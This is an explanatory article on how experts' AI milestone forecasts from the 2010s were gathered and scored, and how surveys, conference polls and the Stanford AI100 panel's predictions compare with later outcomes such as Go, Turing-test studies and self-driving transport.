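# Expert forecasts of AI milestones made in the 2010s, and how they turned out

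## How experts' AI forecasts are collected and scored

AI Impacts' *2016 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2016) describes in full a survey of machine-learning researchers conducted in May and June 2016. For each of several tasks, the researchers gave the year by which they thought an AI system was as likely as not to be able to do it. The median answer was 2023, seven years away, for writing a high-school history essay that would earn high grades and get past plagiarism detectors. The median was 2066, fifty years away, for "routinely and autonomously" proving theorems fit for the top mathematics journals, including coming up with the theorems.

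Both forecasts describe an achievement, known as a milestone, and attach a date and a probability to it. A prediction that AI will transform education has no such details to check. The year 2023 has passed, so readers can check whether a machine could write the essay by then. The date in the mathematics forecast is another forty years away, but the same researchers also gave a 10% chance of a machine proving the theorems by 2026, so even a very long forecast includes some prediction about the near future.

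### Ways of asking

The traditional way to get a joint opinion from specialists is to hold a meeting. *The Delphi Method* (Dalkey, 1969), a report for the American research organisation RAND, lists three problems with such meetings. The people who talk most sway the group, although how much someone talks has very little to do with how much they know. Much of the conversation serves the members' own interests. People also drift towards what the others seem to think. A panel that signs a joint report has another reason to be cautious, since every member must accept every sentence, and it is easier to agree on a vague statement than on a date.

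In a published roundtable, an editor asks a handful of specialists for written answers and publishes them side by side. Contributors can't interrupt one another, and readers can see where they disagree. But the editor chooses the contributors, who write for an audience under their own names and often answer slightly different questions. The roundtable may not produce a group figure to score.

The results of a conference poll depend heavily on the conference, because selecting attendees at random does not correct for who chose to attend. Gruetzemacher, Paradice and Lee (2019), in *Forecasting Transformative AI*, approached people at random at three AI conferences in 2018. Of the 406 who gave an email address, 164 (40.4%) completed the questionnaire, a high rate for this kind of work. The conference a person attended made a statistically significant difference to every forecast. People at the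 conference devoted to human-level AI gave earlier dates, and were more confident in them, than people at the two general conferences.

RAND developed the Delphi method to avoid the problems of committees. Participants answer a questionnaire anonymously. The organisers send back a summary, usually the median and the range of the middle half of the answers, and everyone answers again. After several rounds, the organisers take the median as the group's opinion. Dalkey tested this in 1968 on questions with known answers, such as how many telephones Africa had in 1965. Ten graduate students, in two groups of five, answered half of twenty questions by discussion and half by questionnaire. The questionnaire median was closer to the truth on 13 questions and the discussion consensus on 7, a difference that is not statistically significant on its own. In a second experiment, with 23 people, anonymous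 feedback improved the group's median on 8 of 20 questions and worsened it on 4. The face-to-face discussion that followed improved the group's answer on 9 questions and worsened it on 8. Dalkey concluded that discussion more often than not makes an estimate worse. The results are suggestive, but students estimating almanac facts are in a different position from researchers forecasting the future of their field.

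Delphi panels also tend towards agreement, because people who see the median answer tend to move towards it. Dalkey found that this movement usually helped, but noted that it would be undesirable if it led away from the right answer. *RAND Methodological Guidance for Conducting and Critically Appraising Delphi Panels* (Khodyakov, Grant and colleagues, 2023) describes the method as meant to develop group consensus. If ten experts' answers range from 2025 to 2090 at first and cluster around 2040 after three rounds, the experts look better informed, but they may have learned little except what the others think.

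In a mailed survey, the organisers send the same questions to everyone on a list, such as all the authors at a conference. The experts don't interact, so they can't defer to one another, and the concern is instead who replies. *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (Grace, Salvatier and colleagues, 2017) reports that 21% of 1,634 authors responded in 2016. The response rate in the 2023 edition was 15%. AI Impacts' *FAQ* on its methods compares that figure with 4% for another recent survey of AI researchers. It also describes how the organisers address the problem by paying respondents, sending reminders, and keeping the invitation vague, mentioning only "the future of AI progress".

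Surveyors also check who didn't respond. Most groups responded at similar rates in 2023, according to *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, the journal paper on that year's survey. One exception was researchers with a first degree from Asia, who were only 84% as likely as average to reply. They tended to give earlier dates for machines outperforming people at every task, so the forecast dates would probably have been slightly earlier if everyone had replied.

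Demographic checks can miss differences in opinion between people who answer a survey and people who don't. A reader commenting on Grace's *Survey of 2,778 AI authors* (2024) objected that researchers who are unworried about AI may never have opened the survey, and would have answered it differently. AI Impacts replied that respondents who had hardly thought about the social impact of very capable machines gave the same median chance of human extinction or a similar disaster as everyone else, 5%. That is a good reply about risk, but it leaves open whether enthusiasm for fast progress makes people more likely to answer questions about dates.

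Scored tournaments give forecasters an incentive to be accurate rather than to sound impressive. Participants give probabilities for questions with a deadline and a written rule for settling them, and receive a score once the answer is known. Some questions are very precise. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines*, for example, specialists, members of the public and superforecasters (generalists with a proven record in such tournaments) forecast when an AI model will succeed 80% of the time on software tasks that take a human expert at least eight hours.

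Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, credit public forecasting platforms with good results on well-specified, short-term questions. They add that a milestone defined narrowly enough to be judged is usually easier to reach than the broad idea behind it, so the platforms' dates for human-level AI are probably too early as answers to the broader question. The research organisation Rethink Priorities found few public, scored forecasts made more than about a year ahead. In the data it did find, people overestimated the chance that events would happen, and this tendency seemed stronger in longer-range forecasts.

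Whatever the format, organisers usually summarise the answers with a median. One reason to use the median is that it is always at least as close to the true date as half of the individual forecasts. If the true date is later than the median, everyone who gave the median or an earlier date, at least half the group, missed by at least as much as the median did. The same reasoning applies if the true date is earlier. The median can still be badly wrong if most forecasters err in the same direction.

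### Three years instead of one

A single year doesn't show how sure the forecaster is, so many surveys ask for the years by which a milestone has a 10%, 50% and 90% chance of having been reached. The median answers in 2016 were 2018, 2023 and 2031 for the essay, and 2026, 2066 and 2106 for the theorems.

The essay forecast gives a 50% chance that the milestone arrives after 2023 and a 10% chance that it arrives after 2031. If a machine first managed the essay in 2025, the milestone would be later than the median date but well within the forecast's range. Even good forecasters should see half their milestones arrive after the median date, so one late arrival is little evidence of a bad forecast. Twenty misses in the same direction would be stronger evidence, but they might not be independent, since one better language model can bring essays, factual questions and simple programming within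 reach in the same year.

The wording of a question alone can also change the dates researchers give, which is called a framing effect. Half the researchers in 2016 gave the chance that each milestone would be within reach in 10, 20 and 50 years, instead of naming years. For the essay, their median answers were 25% within ten years and 50% within twenty, which puts the even chance at 2036, thirteen years later than the date from the group that named years. AI Impacts describes later dates as a consistent result of asking for percentages. But Levermore (2023), who scored the survey's milestones for Rethink Priorities, compared ten of them and found later dates for five, no difference for three and earlier dates for two.

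Grace and colleagues had no clear guidance on which wording gives better forecasts, so they used both. They fitted a smooth probability curve to each person's three answers and averaged the curves. The averaged curve reaches 50% 9.6 years after the survey for the essay, around 2026, and 43.4 years after it for the theorems, around 2059. Articles that give 2023 for the essay and articles that give 2026 may both be reporting the survey correctly.

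### Calibration and the Brier score

Calibration is how closely stated probabilities match how often the events happen. A weather forecaster is well calibrated if it rains on about 70 of every 100 days for which she forecast a 70% chance of rain. Judging calibration takes many forecasts, and there are often very few AI milestone forecasts with similar stated probabilities.

Meteorologists were also the people who needed a single grade for a set of forecasts. Brier (1950), in *Verification of Forecasts Expressed in Terms of Probability*, wrote from the US Weather Bureau that his profession had argued about verification for more than half a century, partly because it could not agree on a scale of goodness. The measure that now carries his name is the average squared gap between forecast and outcome. University of Virginia Library's *A Brief on Brier Scores* gives the usual formula:

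Brier score = (1/N) × sum of (f − o)²

Here N is the number of events, f is the forecast probability of each, and o is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. Lower is better. Take three invented milestones, all with a deadline at the end of 2025:

| Invented milestone | Forecast (f) | Outcome (o) | Gap | Gap squared |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Name any garden bird from its song | 0.80 | 1 (happened) | 0.20 | 0.04 |
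| Make a hotel bed as fast as the staff | 0.60 | 0 (did not) | 0.60 | 0.36 |
| Win a national poetry prize | 0.10 | 0 (did not) | 0.10 | 0.01 |

The squared gaps add up to 0.41, and dividing by three gives a score of about 0.14. Someone who said 50% every time would have scored 0.25, and random guesses between 0% and 100% average 0.33. Squaring the gaps makes confident mistakes count heavily. If the machine had won the poetry prize, the last gap would have been 0.90, its square 0.81, and the score 0.40.

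A forecaster can also get a low Brier score without distinguishing likely milestones from unlikely ones. If one of ten milestones arrives, a forecaster who gave each a 10% chance is perfectly calibrated and scores 0.09, but her forecasts don't indicate which one to expect. A second forecaster, who gave 60% to the one that arrived and 10% to the other nine, scores 0.025. Her forecasts are far more useful, although her calibration is worse because her only 60% event happened and none of her 10% events did. *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters* (2025) makes the general point that calibration can penalise useful forecasting. A Brier score is most informative when compared with another forecaster's score on the same questions.

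To score forecasts of dated milestones, the scorer must first turn years into probabilities. Levermore needed the experts' probability for a point five and a half years after the survey, which the survey had not asked for, so he used the percentage they had given for the latest earlier date. For the essay, with 10% at two years and 50% at seven, he used 10%. A straight line between the two points would have given 38%. The choice of method changes the score even though the experts' answers are the same. If machines still can't write the essay, Levermore's method adds a penalty of 0.01 and the straight line adds 0.14. If a machine can write it, the penalties are 0.81 and 0.38.

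### Possible, demonstrated or in use

The 2016 survey called a task feasible if one of the best-resourced labs could build a system for it in under a year, should it choose to. Outsiders can rarely observe this, so Levermore counted a task as feasible only if a system had publicly demonstrated it, and noted that this probably made his count too low. A task may be feasible without a demonstration if no lab has tried it. For example, one of the survey's milestones was to beat the best human players at new levels of the video game Angry Birds, which a leading lab might not consider a priority.

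Adoption, meaning actual use in the economy or daily life, can come before or after a milestone is reached. The survey asked when machines could handle telephone banking as well as human operators. A bank might have such a system and still keep its staff because of law or habit. Another bank might install a worse system before the milestone is reached because it is cheap.

The length of the gap varies a great deal. Sarma and colleagues cite research on American factories, where sector-wide productivity gains came two to four decades after electricity first arrived. They also note that ChatGPT reached 100 million users within two months. They argue that an AI researcher who expects human-level AI by 2030 and an economist who expects no major effect on jobs before 2045 may both be right.

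Even when everyone agrees to look for a public demonstration, a milestone's wording can leave room for dispute. Levermore marked the history essay as not yet achieved in February 2023, but the survey had not specified how high "high grades" had to be, or whether "plagiarism detectors" meant only software that finds copied passages or also the newer kind that looks for machine-written text. A more lenient judge could have passed the same ChatGPT essays. Levermore counted 10 of the 32 milestones as reached, with a 90% range of 7 to 15.

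### Scoring an unfinished record

Suppose experts give ten milestones the same median date, ten years away, and are exactly right, with five arriving before the date and five after. A check in year six might find that three have been reached, all of them early. It would be true that every milestone reached so far had beaten its forecast, but this would be no evidence that the experts were too cautious, because no milestone can arrive late until after year ten.

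One remedy is to count only milestones whose median date has passed. The history essay qualifies, since we can check whether a machine could write it by the end of 2023. The theorems do not qualify until 2066, and until then they can be counted only as early, never as late. But if a milestone arrives decades before its median date, this rule excludes real evidence about the forecasters.

Scoring every milestone at one fixed date avoids that loss. The experts gave the theorems a 10% chance by 2026, and that forecast can be scored in 2026 whether or not the milestone has been reached. The scorer must include every milestone on the list, reached or not, so that hits and misses count equally. But such a score tests only the early part of each forecast. When Levermore scored the survey in 2023, the experts had given 24 of the 32 milestones less than a 50% chance of being reached by then, so he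 was mostly testing whether they had been right to think "probably not yet". He said it was a little too early for a good picture of their accuracy, and expected to have about twice as much data after another five years.

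## Conference polls on human-level AI, 2006 to 2013

Researchers who forecast human-level AI in the 2010s knew that the founders of their field had made similar forecasts and been wrong. Herbert Simon predicted in 1957 that a computer would be world chess champion within ten years, but it took forty. The mathematician I. J. Good guessed in 1962 that intelligent machines would set off an explosion of scientific progress around 1978. By 1970 he expected an "ultraintelligent machine" in 1994, give or take ten years. Marvin Minsky wrote in 1967 that the problem of creating AI would be "substantially solved" within a generation.

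Muehlhauser (2016), who traced many such quotations to their sources for the foundation Open Philanthropy, agrees that AI hype peaked between 1956 and 1973, but found that people often exaggerate how much there was. Simon's best-known prediction, from 1960, was that machines would be able to do any work a man can do within twenty years. But in the same passage he expected people to keep an economic advantage in rough manual work, operating earth-moving equipment and face-to-face services. A 1970 article in *Life* magazine quoted Minsky as expecting a machine with the general intelligence of an average person in three to eight years. Minsky denied saying it, and his denial is easy to believe because the article has many other errors, such as calling Alan Turing "Ronald".

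The one known poll from the period was also more cautious than the famous quotations. In 1972 the British AI researcher Donald Michie asked 67 computer scientists in or near the field when computers would show adult human intelligence. According to Muehlhauser, 27% said within 20 years, 32% said 20 to 50 years and 42% said more than 50. In AI Impacts' *Similarity Between Historical and Contemporary AI Predictions*, the poll's median of fifty years is the third most distant of eleven surveys. That median is rough, because Michie seems to have offered no option between 20 and 50 years. All six of the public predictions from before 1980 that AI Impacts collected put human-level AI less than 30 years away, so the scientists who published dates were apparently more optimistic than their colleagues.

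### Dartmouth, 2006

In July 2006 Dartmouth College held the AI@50 conference, fifty years after the summer workshop there that gave the field its name. Participants answered multiple-choice questions using wireless handsets. The organisers did not publish the results, but *Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence* (Müller and Bostrom, 2016) includes some of them. One question was when, at the earliest, machines would be able to simulate learning and "every other aspect of human intelligence". Of 123 voters, 41% said in more than 50 years, 41% said never, and 5% said within ten years.

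All the surviving members of the 1956 workshop attended the conference, as did a group of graduate students. AI Impacts' *AI@50 Survey* repeats Muehlhauser's warnings that many of the voters were probably students and that some may have thought "every aspect" included consciousness. Another vote on the same day makes the second warning more plausible. Asked how soon people would understand the brain's architecture well enough to simulate human thought on a machine, only 14% of voters said never, and 46% said within 50 years.

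### AGI-09 and the Turing test

The next poll took place among people who had chosen to work on the problem. The AGI-09 conference, in Washington DC in March 2009, was for researchers in artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning systems with broad abilities like a person's. Baum, Goertzel and Goertzel (2011), in *How long until human-level AI?*, questioned 21 of those attending. Eleven worked in academia, six of them as PhD students, and all but four of the 21 were doing AI research. Sandberg and Bostrom (2011), in *Machine Intelligence Survey*, give the median answers for three milestones:

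| Milestone | 10% chance by | 50% chance by | 90% chance by |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pass third-grade school tests (about age nine) | 2020 | 2030 | 2075 |
| Pass a Turing test | 2020 | 2040 | 2075 |
| Do Nobel-quality science | 2020 | 2045 | 2100 |

The respondents agreed that the fourth milestone, superhuman intelligence, would come last or at the same time as another, but they disagreed about the order of the other three. In *How Long Till Human-Level AI?*, Goertzel, Baum and Goertzel (2010) quote one who thought the school test might come first, because an AI with better language processing could pass it without being as intelligent as a child. Others thought Nobel-quality science would be easier than the Turing test, in which a machine has to hide its strengths and fake human irrationality and emotion.

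The school test came first, much as that respondent described. By 2023, seven years before the median date, language models were passing written exams meant for much older pupils. It is less clear whether they could solve every kind of problem a nine-year-old can, and the milestone's wording could be read as requiring either.

In a Turing test, a judge exchanges typed messages with a machine and a person and tries to tell which is which. In 2014, the promoters of a chatbot called Eugene Goostman wrongly announced that it had passed by fooling 33% of judges. Aaronson pointed out in *My Conversation with "Eugene Goostman"* that Turing had predicted a 30% success rate by 2000 but never set that rate as the pass mark, and that Turing's own sample dialogue was far beyond any chatbot in 2014.

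*Large Language Models Pass the Turing Test* (Jones and Bergen, 2025) provided much stronger evidence. Judges talked to a person and a model for five minutes, then chose the one they thought was human. They chose OpenAI's GPT-4.5 73% of the time and Meta's Llama 3.1 56% of the time. They chose ELIZA, a simple chatbot from the 1960s, 23% of the time and GPT-4o 21% of the time, according to BGR's *Study Shows AI Can Pass The Turing Test More Reliably Than Humans*. PNAS published the study in May 2026. GPT-5 also passed a version of the test, according to *AI passed the Turing test. The unsettling part is how* (Popular AI, 2026).

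The two successful models had instructions to play a young, introverted person who spends a lot of time online. *AI has passed the Turing test* (Rao, 2026) reports that without this persona, judges picked GPT-4.5 as the human 36% of the time and Llama 38%. The AGI-09 respondents who stressed human quirks were therefore right about what the test demands, but they overestimated how hard the quirks would be to fake, since a written prompt was enough.

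Later results are mixed. In *Cultural Competence in Context* (2026), a Finnish experiment, judges made the right final choice in 17 of 36 games and the wrong one in 16, and were undecided in three. The model met the researchers' preset standard for a pass, although they had expected Finnish language and culture to make imitation harder. With only 36 games, the result doesn't rule out that judges would be right 60% of the time. *A Rigorous Turing Test* (Temtsin, Kaber and colleagues, 2025) followed Turing's instructions more closely and found that only one participant misidentified the model. It calls claims of a pass premature. But its keywords list GPT-4, an older model, and GPT-4o also did badly with Jones and Bergen's judges, so the studies may conflict less than they seem to. *Turing-like tests for language and vision demonstrate a narrowing gap* (Zhang, Pavarino and colleagues, 2026)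 reports 72,191 tests on six kinds of task, including conversation and image captioning, and found that the gap between people and AI was narrowing.

AI Impacts' *AGI-09 Survey* notes that some of the 2009 respondents asked which Turing test was meant, and that the organisers told them to think of a one-hour test, because chatbots might find a way to game a five-minute one. Jones and Bergen's main experiments lasted five minutes. A replication had conversations of up to 15 minutes, according to Asharq Al-Awsat's *دراسة تختبر قدرة الذكاء الاصطناعي على تقليد البشر في المحادثة*, a newspaper report in Arabic. The five-minute test was therefore passed about fifteen years before the median date, but these experiments don't show whether a model could pass a one-hour test. GPT-4.5 is now well behind the best models, so it looks very likely that a model will pass the one-hour test before 2040.

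Nobel-quality science has no agreed test. AI systems were contributing to original mathematics and science by 2026, so someone who counts work done with human guidance could say this milestone was reached almost twenty years early. Someone who requires the machine to choose the problem and do the research alone could reasonably say it has not been reached yet. *When Will AI Surpass Human Intelligence?*, a summary by destinyland on Slashdot, reports that seven of the 21 respondents expected Nobel-level work within 20 years, or by 2029. Superhuman intelligence across the board has not arrived, so the order implied by the median dates has held up so far.

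The respondents were less perceptive about the effect of funding. When asked to imagine research funding of $100 billion a year, they changed their dates by only a few years, though some saw a figure of $1 billion because of a typo. Many thought progress depended on theoretical breakthroughs by a few dedicated people, and several thought a large increase in funding would slow it down. But the models that passed the short Turing test came from OpenAI and Meta, two of the best-funded AI developers.

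### Oxford, 2011 to 2013

The Future of Humanity Institute, a research centre at Oxford University, polled attendees at its Winter Intelligence conference on 16 January 2011. Sandberg and Bostrom collected 35 forms, a response rate of about 41%. Eight respondents worked in AI and robotics, eight in computer science and engineering, six in philosophy, and the rest in other disciplines and business. Sandberg and Bostrom asked when a machine would be able to substitute for people in virtually all cognitive tasks, including those needing scientific creativity, common sense or social skills. The median years were 2028 for a 10% chance, 2050 for 50% and 2150 for 90%. The middle half of the answers for the 50% year ran from 2040 to 2080, and two people thought such a machine was impossible.

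On the same form, respondents estimated the probability that IBM's Watson computer would beat the champions of the television quiz *Jeopardy* in a match less than a month away. The median estimate was 64.5%, and Watson won. That gives the median forecast a Brier score of about 0.13, better than the 0.25 for a forecast of 50%. One question about a quiz show a few weeks away is little evidence of how well the same people can forecast forty years ahead.

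Müller and Bostrom ran the largest of these polls, in 2012 and 2013, with four groups of specialists. They defined high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) as a machine that can "carry out most human professions at least as well as a ...". This is a lower bar than doing every task better and more cheaply than people, the definition in AI Impacts' later surveys. Respondents had to assume that science would continue without major disruption. Their median answers were:

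| Group | Replies | 10% | 50% | 90% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Conference on the philosophy and theory of AI, Thessaloniki | 43 of 88 | 2023 | 2048 | 2080 |
| Two AGI conferences, Oxford | 72 of 111 | 2022 | 2040 | 2065 |
| Greek Association for Artificial Intelligence | 26 of 250 | 2020 | 2050 | 2093 |
| 100 most-cited AI authors | 29 of 100 | 2024 | 2050 | 2070 |
| All | 170 of 549 | 2022 | 2040 | 2075 |

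The overall median of 2040 comes largely from one group. People from the AGI conferences made up 42% of the replies and had a median of 2040, while the other three groups had medians of 2048 or 2050. Müller and Bostrom allow for this by summarising the result as 2040 to 2050. The averages also leave out everyone who ticked "never", which was 4% of respondents for the 50% year and 16.5% for the 90% year. Counting "never" as later than any date could only move the medians later.

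The groups disagreed more about what would happen once HLMI existed. The AGI group's median estimate was a 90% chance that machines would greatly surpass people in most professions within 30 years of that point, while the most-cited authors' median was 50%.

People who thought the whole subject misguided may not have replied. The philosopher Hubert Dreyfus, a keynote speaker at the Thessaloniki conference, refused to fill in what he called a "biased questionnaire". Müller and Bostrom followed up with 28 people who had not responded and got three more answers. These gave no sign that the majority who had not replied expected later dates, but three answers are too few to show much either way.

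Respondents also picked the research approaches they thought would contribute most to HLMI, and could choose as many as they liked. Cognitive science came first, with 48%. "Algorithms revealed by computational neuroscience" got 42%, artificial neural networks 40% and large datasets 36%. Most respondents therefore left out neural networks, which, trained on very large datasets, have driven most of the progress since.

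### The 15-to-25-year cluster

Müller and Bostrom warned that people tend to predict AI about 25 years ahead, no matter when they make the prediction. In *How We're Predicting AI*, Armstrong and Sotala (2012) had tested this on 95 dated predictions of human-level AI, which researchers at the Singularity Institute (now the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, or MIRI) had gathered from publications since 1950. Armstrong reduced each prediction to a single year, using the midpoint for ranges. Of the 62 expert predictions, 21 (34%) were for 16 to 25 years ahead, as were 13 of the 33 non-expert predictions (39%). The 15 predictions that had already failed showed a similar pattern. Armstrong and Sotala concluded that experts did no better than amateurs. They thought this unsurprising, since people develop good judgement through quick feedback and AI forecasters get almost none.

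They also tested the theory that forecasters expect AI to arrive just in time to save them from death. Only 12 of 55 predictions fell within five years of the forecaster's expected death, so the data did not support the theory.

The comparison of experts with non-experts was mistaken. Grace noticed in AI Impacts' *Can AI researchers say anything useful about when strong AI will arrive?* that the public spreadsheet had no column for who was an expert. Armstrong and Sotala had apparently used a column recording whether a prediction rested on expert authority or on something else, such as a model. Ray Kurzweil and four others therefore appeared in both groups, and the journalist who wrote the *Life* article counted as an expert. Armstrong then redid the figures by occupation. AGI researchers placed 54% of their predictions 10 to 25 years ahead, futurists 47%, other AI researchers 27%, and everyone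 else 13%.

Sotala (2016), in *Error in Armstrong and Sotala 2012*, accepted the correction but argued that the broader case against expert forecasts still holds, because experts disagree widely, many past predictions failed, and the psychology of expertise gives little reason to expect them to forecast AI well. The 2011 poll does show wide disagreement, with a forty-year spread in the middle of its answers.

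The comparison with failed predictions is also flawed, because a list of failures always contains too many short-range predictions. If three people in 1990 had predicted AI in 10, 20 and 30 years, the first two predictions would have failed by 2012 and the third would still have been open. AI Impacts argues that if the failures look like the full set despite this, the older and newer predictions must differ.

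Others objected to the sample. AI Impacts' *MIRI AI Predictions Dataset* describes a version cut to 65 entries by removing duplicates, survey results entered as single predictions, repeated predictions by the same person, and some entries collected in a biased way. Muehlhauser found that about 70% of these came from the first AI scientists, a close-knit group of 1990s futurists, or one blogger's interviews in 2011 and 2012. AI Impacts also found that surveys gave dates roughly a decade later than public predictions by similar people. The two Oxford polls fit this pattern, with medians about 27 and 39 years ahead, later than the cluster.

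A forecast can be reasonable even if it always stays the same number of years away. Someone who thinks human-level AI has a 3% chance of arriving in any given year, if it hasn't already, will give it a 50% chance of arriving within about 23 years, whatever year they are asked.

### Which forecasts have come due

The median dates for human-level AI in the polls of 2006 to 2013 were all 2040 or later, so none has arrived. The median dates for the AGI-09 milestones, which run from 2030 to 2045, have not arrived either.

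The median date in Michie's 1972 poll was roughly 2022, which was almost certainly too early. Of his respondents, 27% expected a machine with adult human intelligence by 1992, but none existed. Another 32% expected one between 1992 and 2022, and few people would say that one existed by then. The six people at Dartmouth who said "within 10 years", meaning by 2016, were also wrong.

Müller and Bostrom's respondents gave a 10% chance of high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) by 2022. No machine could do most human professions by that year, which is consistent with their forecast but fits a 1% forecast slightly better. In the 2011 poll, the date for a 10% chance was 2028.

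In the 2011 poll, Sandberg and Bostrom also asked for any milestone that would make people expect human-level AI within five years, which produced some conditional forecasts. One person answered "Turing test or whole brain emulation of a primate". If the five-minute experiments of 2025 count as passing the Turing test, that answer implies human-level AI by 2030, twenty years before the poll's median date. Another respondent wanted a machine that could pass the Turing test and also show logical and creative thinking, and a third thought the milestone had already been reached.

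## Expert panels and roundtables, 2014 to 2018

In 2014 the best programs for the board game Go still needed a head start against a leading professional. That March the program Crazy Stone beat the Japanese player Norimoto Yoda after starting with four extra stones. *Wired* magazine asked its programmer, Rémi Coulom, when a machine would win without a head start. He said maybe ten years, and added that he did not like making predictions. In his book *Superintelligence* (2014), the philosopher Nick Bostrom wrote that Go programs had been gaining about one rank a year and at that rate might beat the world champion in about a decade.

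It took two years for a program to beat a top Go player. AlphaGo, built by Google's lab DeepMind, beat the European champion Fan Hui 5–0 in October 2015. In March 2016 it beat Lee Sedol, one of the strongest players in the world, 4–1. Lee had expected to win 5–0 or 4–1.

Go programs improved faster than Bostrom's trend predicted because the method changed. Programs like Crazy Stone judged a move mainly by playing out large numbers of partly random games from it. AlphaGo also used neural networks, trained on human games and then on games against itself, to pick out promising moves and estimate who was winning.

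DeepMind's researchers wrote in *Nature* that people had thought such a win at Go was at least a decade away. That fairly summarized the best-known forecasts, but they came from a few individuals rather than a poll, and not everyone was so cautious. Feng-hsiung Hsu, who helped build the chess computer Deep Blue, had correctly argued in 2007 that a machine could beat the best Go players within ten years.

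In the same month as Lee's defeat, Oren Etzioni, who ran the Allen Institute for AI, polled the prominent researchers who were fellows of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence. He asked when they expected superintelligence, meaning an intellect well beyond the best human minds in practically every field. According to Timelines Wiki's *Timeline of AI timelines*, 80 of the 193 fellows replied. Of those, none chose the next ten years, 7.5% chose 10 to 25 years, 67.5% chose more than 25 years and 25% chose never.

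The fellows were right about the first ten years, which ended in March 2026. AlphaGo's win did not persuade any of them that superintelligence was close. It may have changed the dates they predicted, but nobody had asked them the same question before the match, so the effect is unknown.

Etzioni's poll asked when superintelligence would arrive, not whether it would be dangerous, but he presented it as evidence that experts did not see superintelligence as a threat. Most of the fellows he polled answered "more than 25 years", which covers both 2045 and 2500. People often quote Müller and Bostrom's poll on the other side of that argument, but the most-cited authors in that poll gave a median date of 2050 for high-level machine intelligence, so many of them could have given Etzioni the same answer.

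### Stanford's panel on life in 2030

Etzioni also sat on the first panel of the One Hundred Year Study on Artificial Intelligence, or AI100, which produced one of the decade's most detailed joint forecasts. The study began at Stanford University in 2014, and a standing committee convenes a new panel every five years. Peter Stone, a computer scientist at the University of Texas at Austin, led the first panel. Its 17 members were mostly AI researchers from universities and companies, with some scholars of law, politics and economics.

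AI100's *Artificial Intelligence and Life in 2030* (2016) describes how AI might change a typical North American city over fifteen years. The committee chose that subject and left out military uses. The panel published a single agreed text with no probabilities, so readers have to judge its confidence by its verbs. The panel wrote that driverless transport "will soon be commonplace", but only that AI "could improve health outcomes".

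The panel divided city life into eight areas. Stone (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence*, revisited each and gave his own opinion. He led the panel, so he is not a neutral judge of its work, but several of his verdicts are unflattering.

The panel was most confident about transport. It expected that by 2030 self-driving vehicles would carry people and packages on time, city-dwellers would own fewer cars and live further from work, and traffic jams and parking problems would be obsolete. By early 2025 driverless taxis and trucks were sharing the roads in some places, but Stone thought that much of what the panel had projected for 2030 now looked reasonable for 2040. He called the reorganisation of cities "futuristic". Driverless taxis have spread further since then, but there is no serious chance that traffic jams will end by 2030. The panel's forecasts each depended on the one before: the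 cars had to drive better than people, then the public had to adopt them, and then people had to move house.

**Entertainment.** The panel expected entertainment to become more interactive, personalised and engaging. Stone judged progress at least as fast as projected. One of his examples was GT Sophy, an AI driver that beat human champions at the racing game Gran Turismo and later became part of the game. The projection was easy to meet, since entertainment was unlikely to become less personalised. If anything, the panel was too modest. The third AI100 report, summarised in *AI100 longitudinal study examines how AI has entered the mainstream* (Smith, 2026), lists the creative industries among the fields that AI is transforming even though people had believed them beyond its reach.

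**Health care.** The panel wrote that AI could help millions of patients if doctors and patients came to trust it and if data rules and other regulations loosened. Stone found that progress in clinics had been relatively slow for much the same reasons, with some success in reading scans and assisting surgeons. He was more excited about research tools such as AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins. AlphaFold's developers received part of the 2024 Nobel Prize in Chemistry.

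**Education.** The panel expected much wider use of AI tutors and similar tools if schools could combine them with face-to-face teaching. Stone thought this still held, but admitted that the panel had not foreseen how important teaching people about AI would become. The Decoder's *Stanford's AI Index 2026 shows rapid progress* (2026) reports that four in five US students now use AI for schoolwork. Only half of middle and high schools have a policy on it, and 6% of teachers call those policies clear. Students' use of AI has become widespread well before 2030, but schools have done much less to combine it with face-to-face teaching.

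**Public safety.** The panel wrote that by 2030 cities and federal agencies would "rely heavily" on AI for surveillance, fraud detection and predicting crime. Stone wrote about growing awareness of biased systems and the growing risk of misuse, but did not say how far this reliance had gone. Fraud is one example of misuse. Infobae's *Stanford midió cinco años de inteligencia artificial* (2026) reports that Americans lost almost $21 billion to internet scams and crimes in 2025, 26% more than the year before, and that the third AI100 panel attributed much of the increase to AI. The first panel warned that people could use AI to do harm, but its overview mentions financial fraud as something AI would help to detect.

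**Home and service robots.** The panel's caution was justified. It expected robots to deliver packages and clean offices, but thought unreliable and expensive hardware would limit them to narrow uses for the foreseeable future. Stone reported that the vacuum cleaner was still the only really successful home robot. His forecast for the next 15 years was much the same as the one from a decade earlier. Computer Weekly's *Habilidades da IA aceleram, mais a confiança do público cai* (2026), on the same Stanford index, reports that AI still does badly at household tasks outside controlled settings.

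**Low-resource communities.** With the right funding, AI could help agencies with tasks such as preventing lead poisoning in children and distributing food. Stone knew of relatively little progress, and blamed a lack of money. He mainly hoped that people could adapt general-purpose tools cheaply. The projection depended so heavily on funding that slow progress does not count against it.

The panel thought AI would mostly replace tasks rather than whole jobs in the near term, though it named taxi and truck driving as exceptions. Stone called this broadly accurate because few if any jobs had disappeared entirely. The evidence since then is mixed. Infobae reports weaker employment among young workers in occupations exposed to AI in the United States, but no effect on earnings or hours in Denmark.

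According to Stone, the panel expected transport and entertainment to change first, and the workplace, home robots and low-resource communities to change last. Its clearest mistake was about transport. The workplace has changed earlier in the sequence than the panel expected, because office software turned out to be much easier to change than traffic.

The panel made a larger mistake in expecting AI to arrive as separate, specialised systems. It wrote that each application "requires years of focused research and a careful, unique construction", and that life-changing products do not arrive as "a bolt from the blue". *A Century Long Commitment to Assessing Artificial Intelligence* (Grosz and Stone, 2018) explains that the panel concentrated on specialised systems because general intelligence was "much further from realization". ChatGPT, released four years later, could tutor a student, draft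 a letter and write a program without years of separate construction for each. The panel's description stayed accurate longest in transport and robotics, where someone still has to build and test a machine.

### Stone on superhuman AI

The 2016 text also states that there is "no race of superhuman robots on the horizon or probably even possible". Stone repeated the sentence in 2025 and wrote that he still stood by it, but he left out the words "or probably even possible". He added that the models of 2025 did not come close to fully replicating human intelligence. He saw little risk that they would soon get out of control and threaten humanity's existence, at least compared with nuclear weapons and pandemics.

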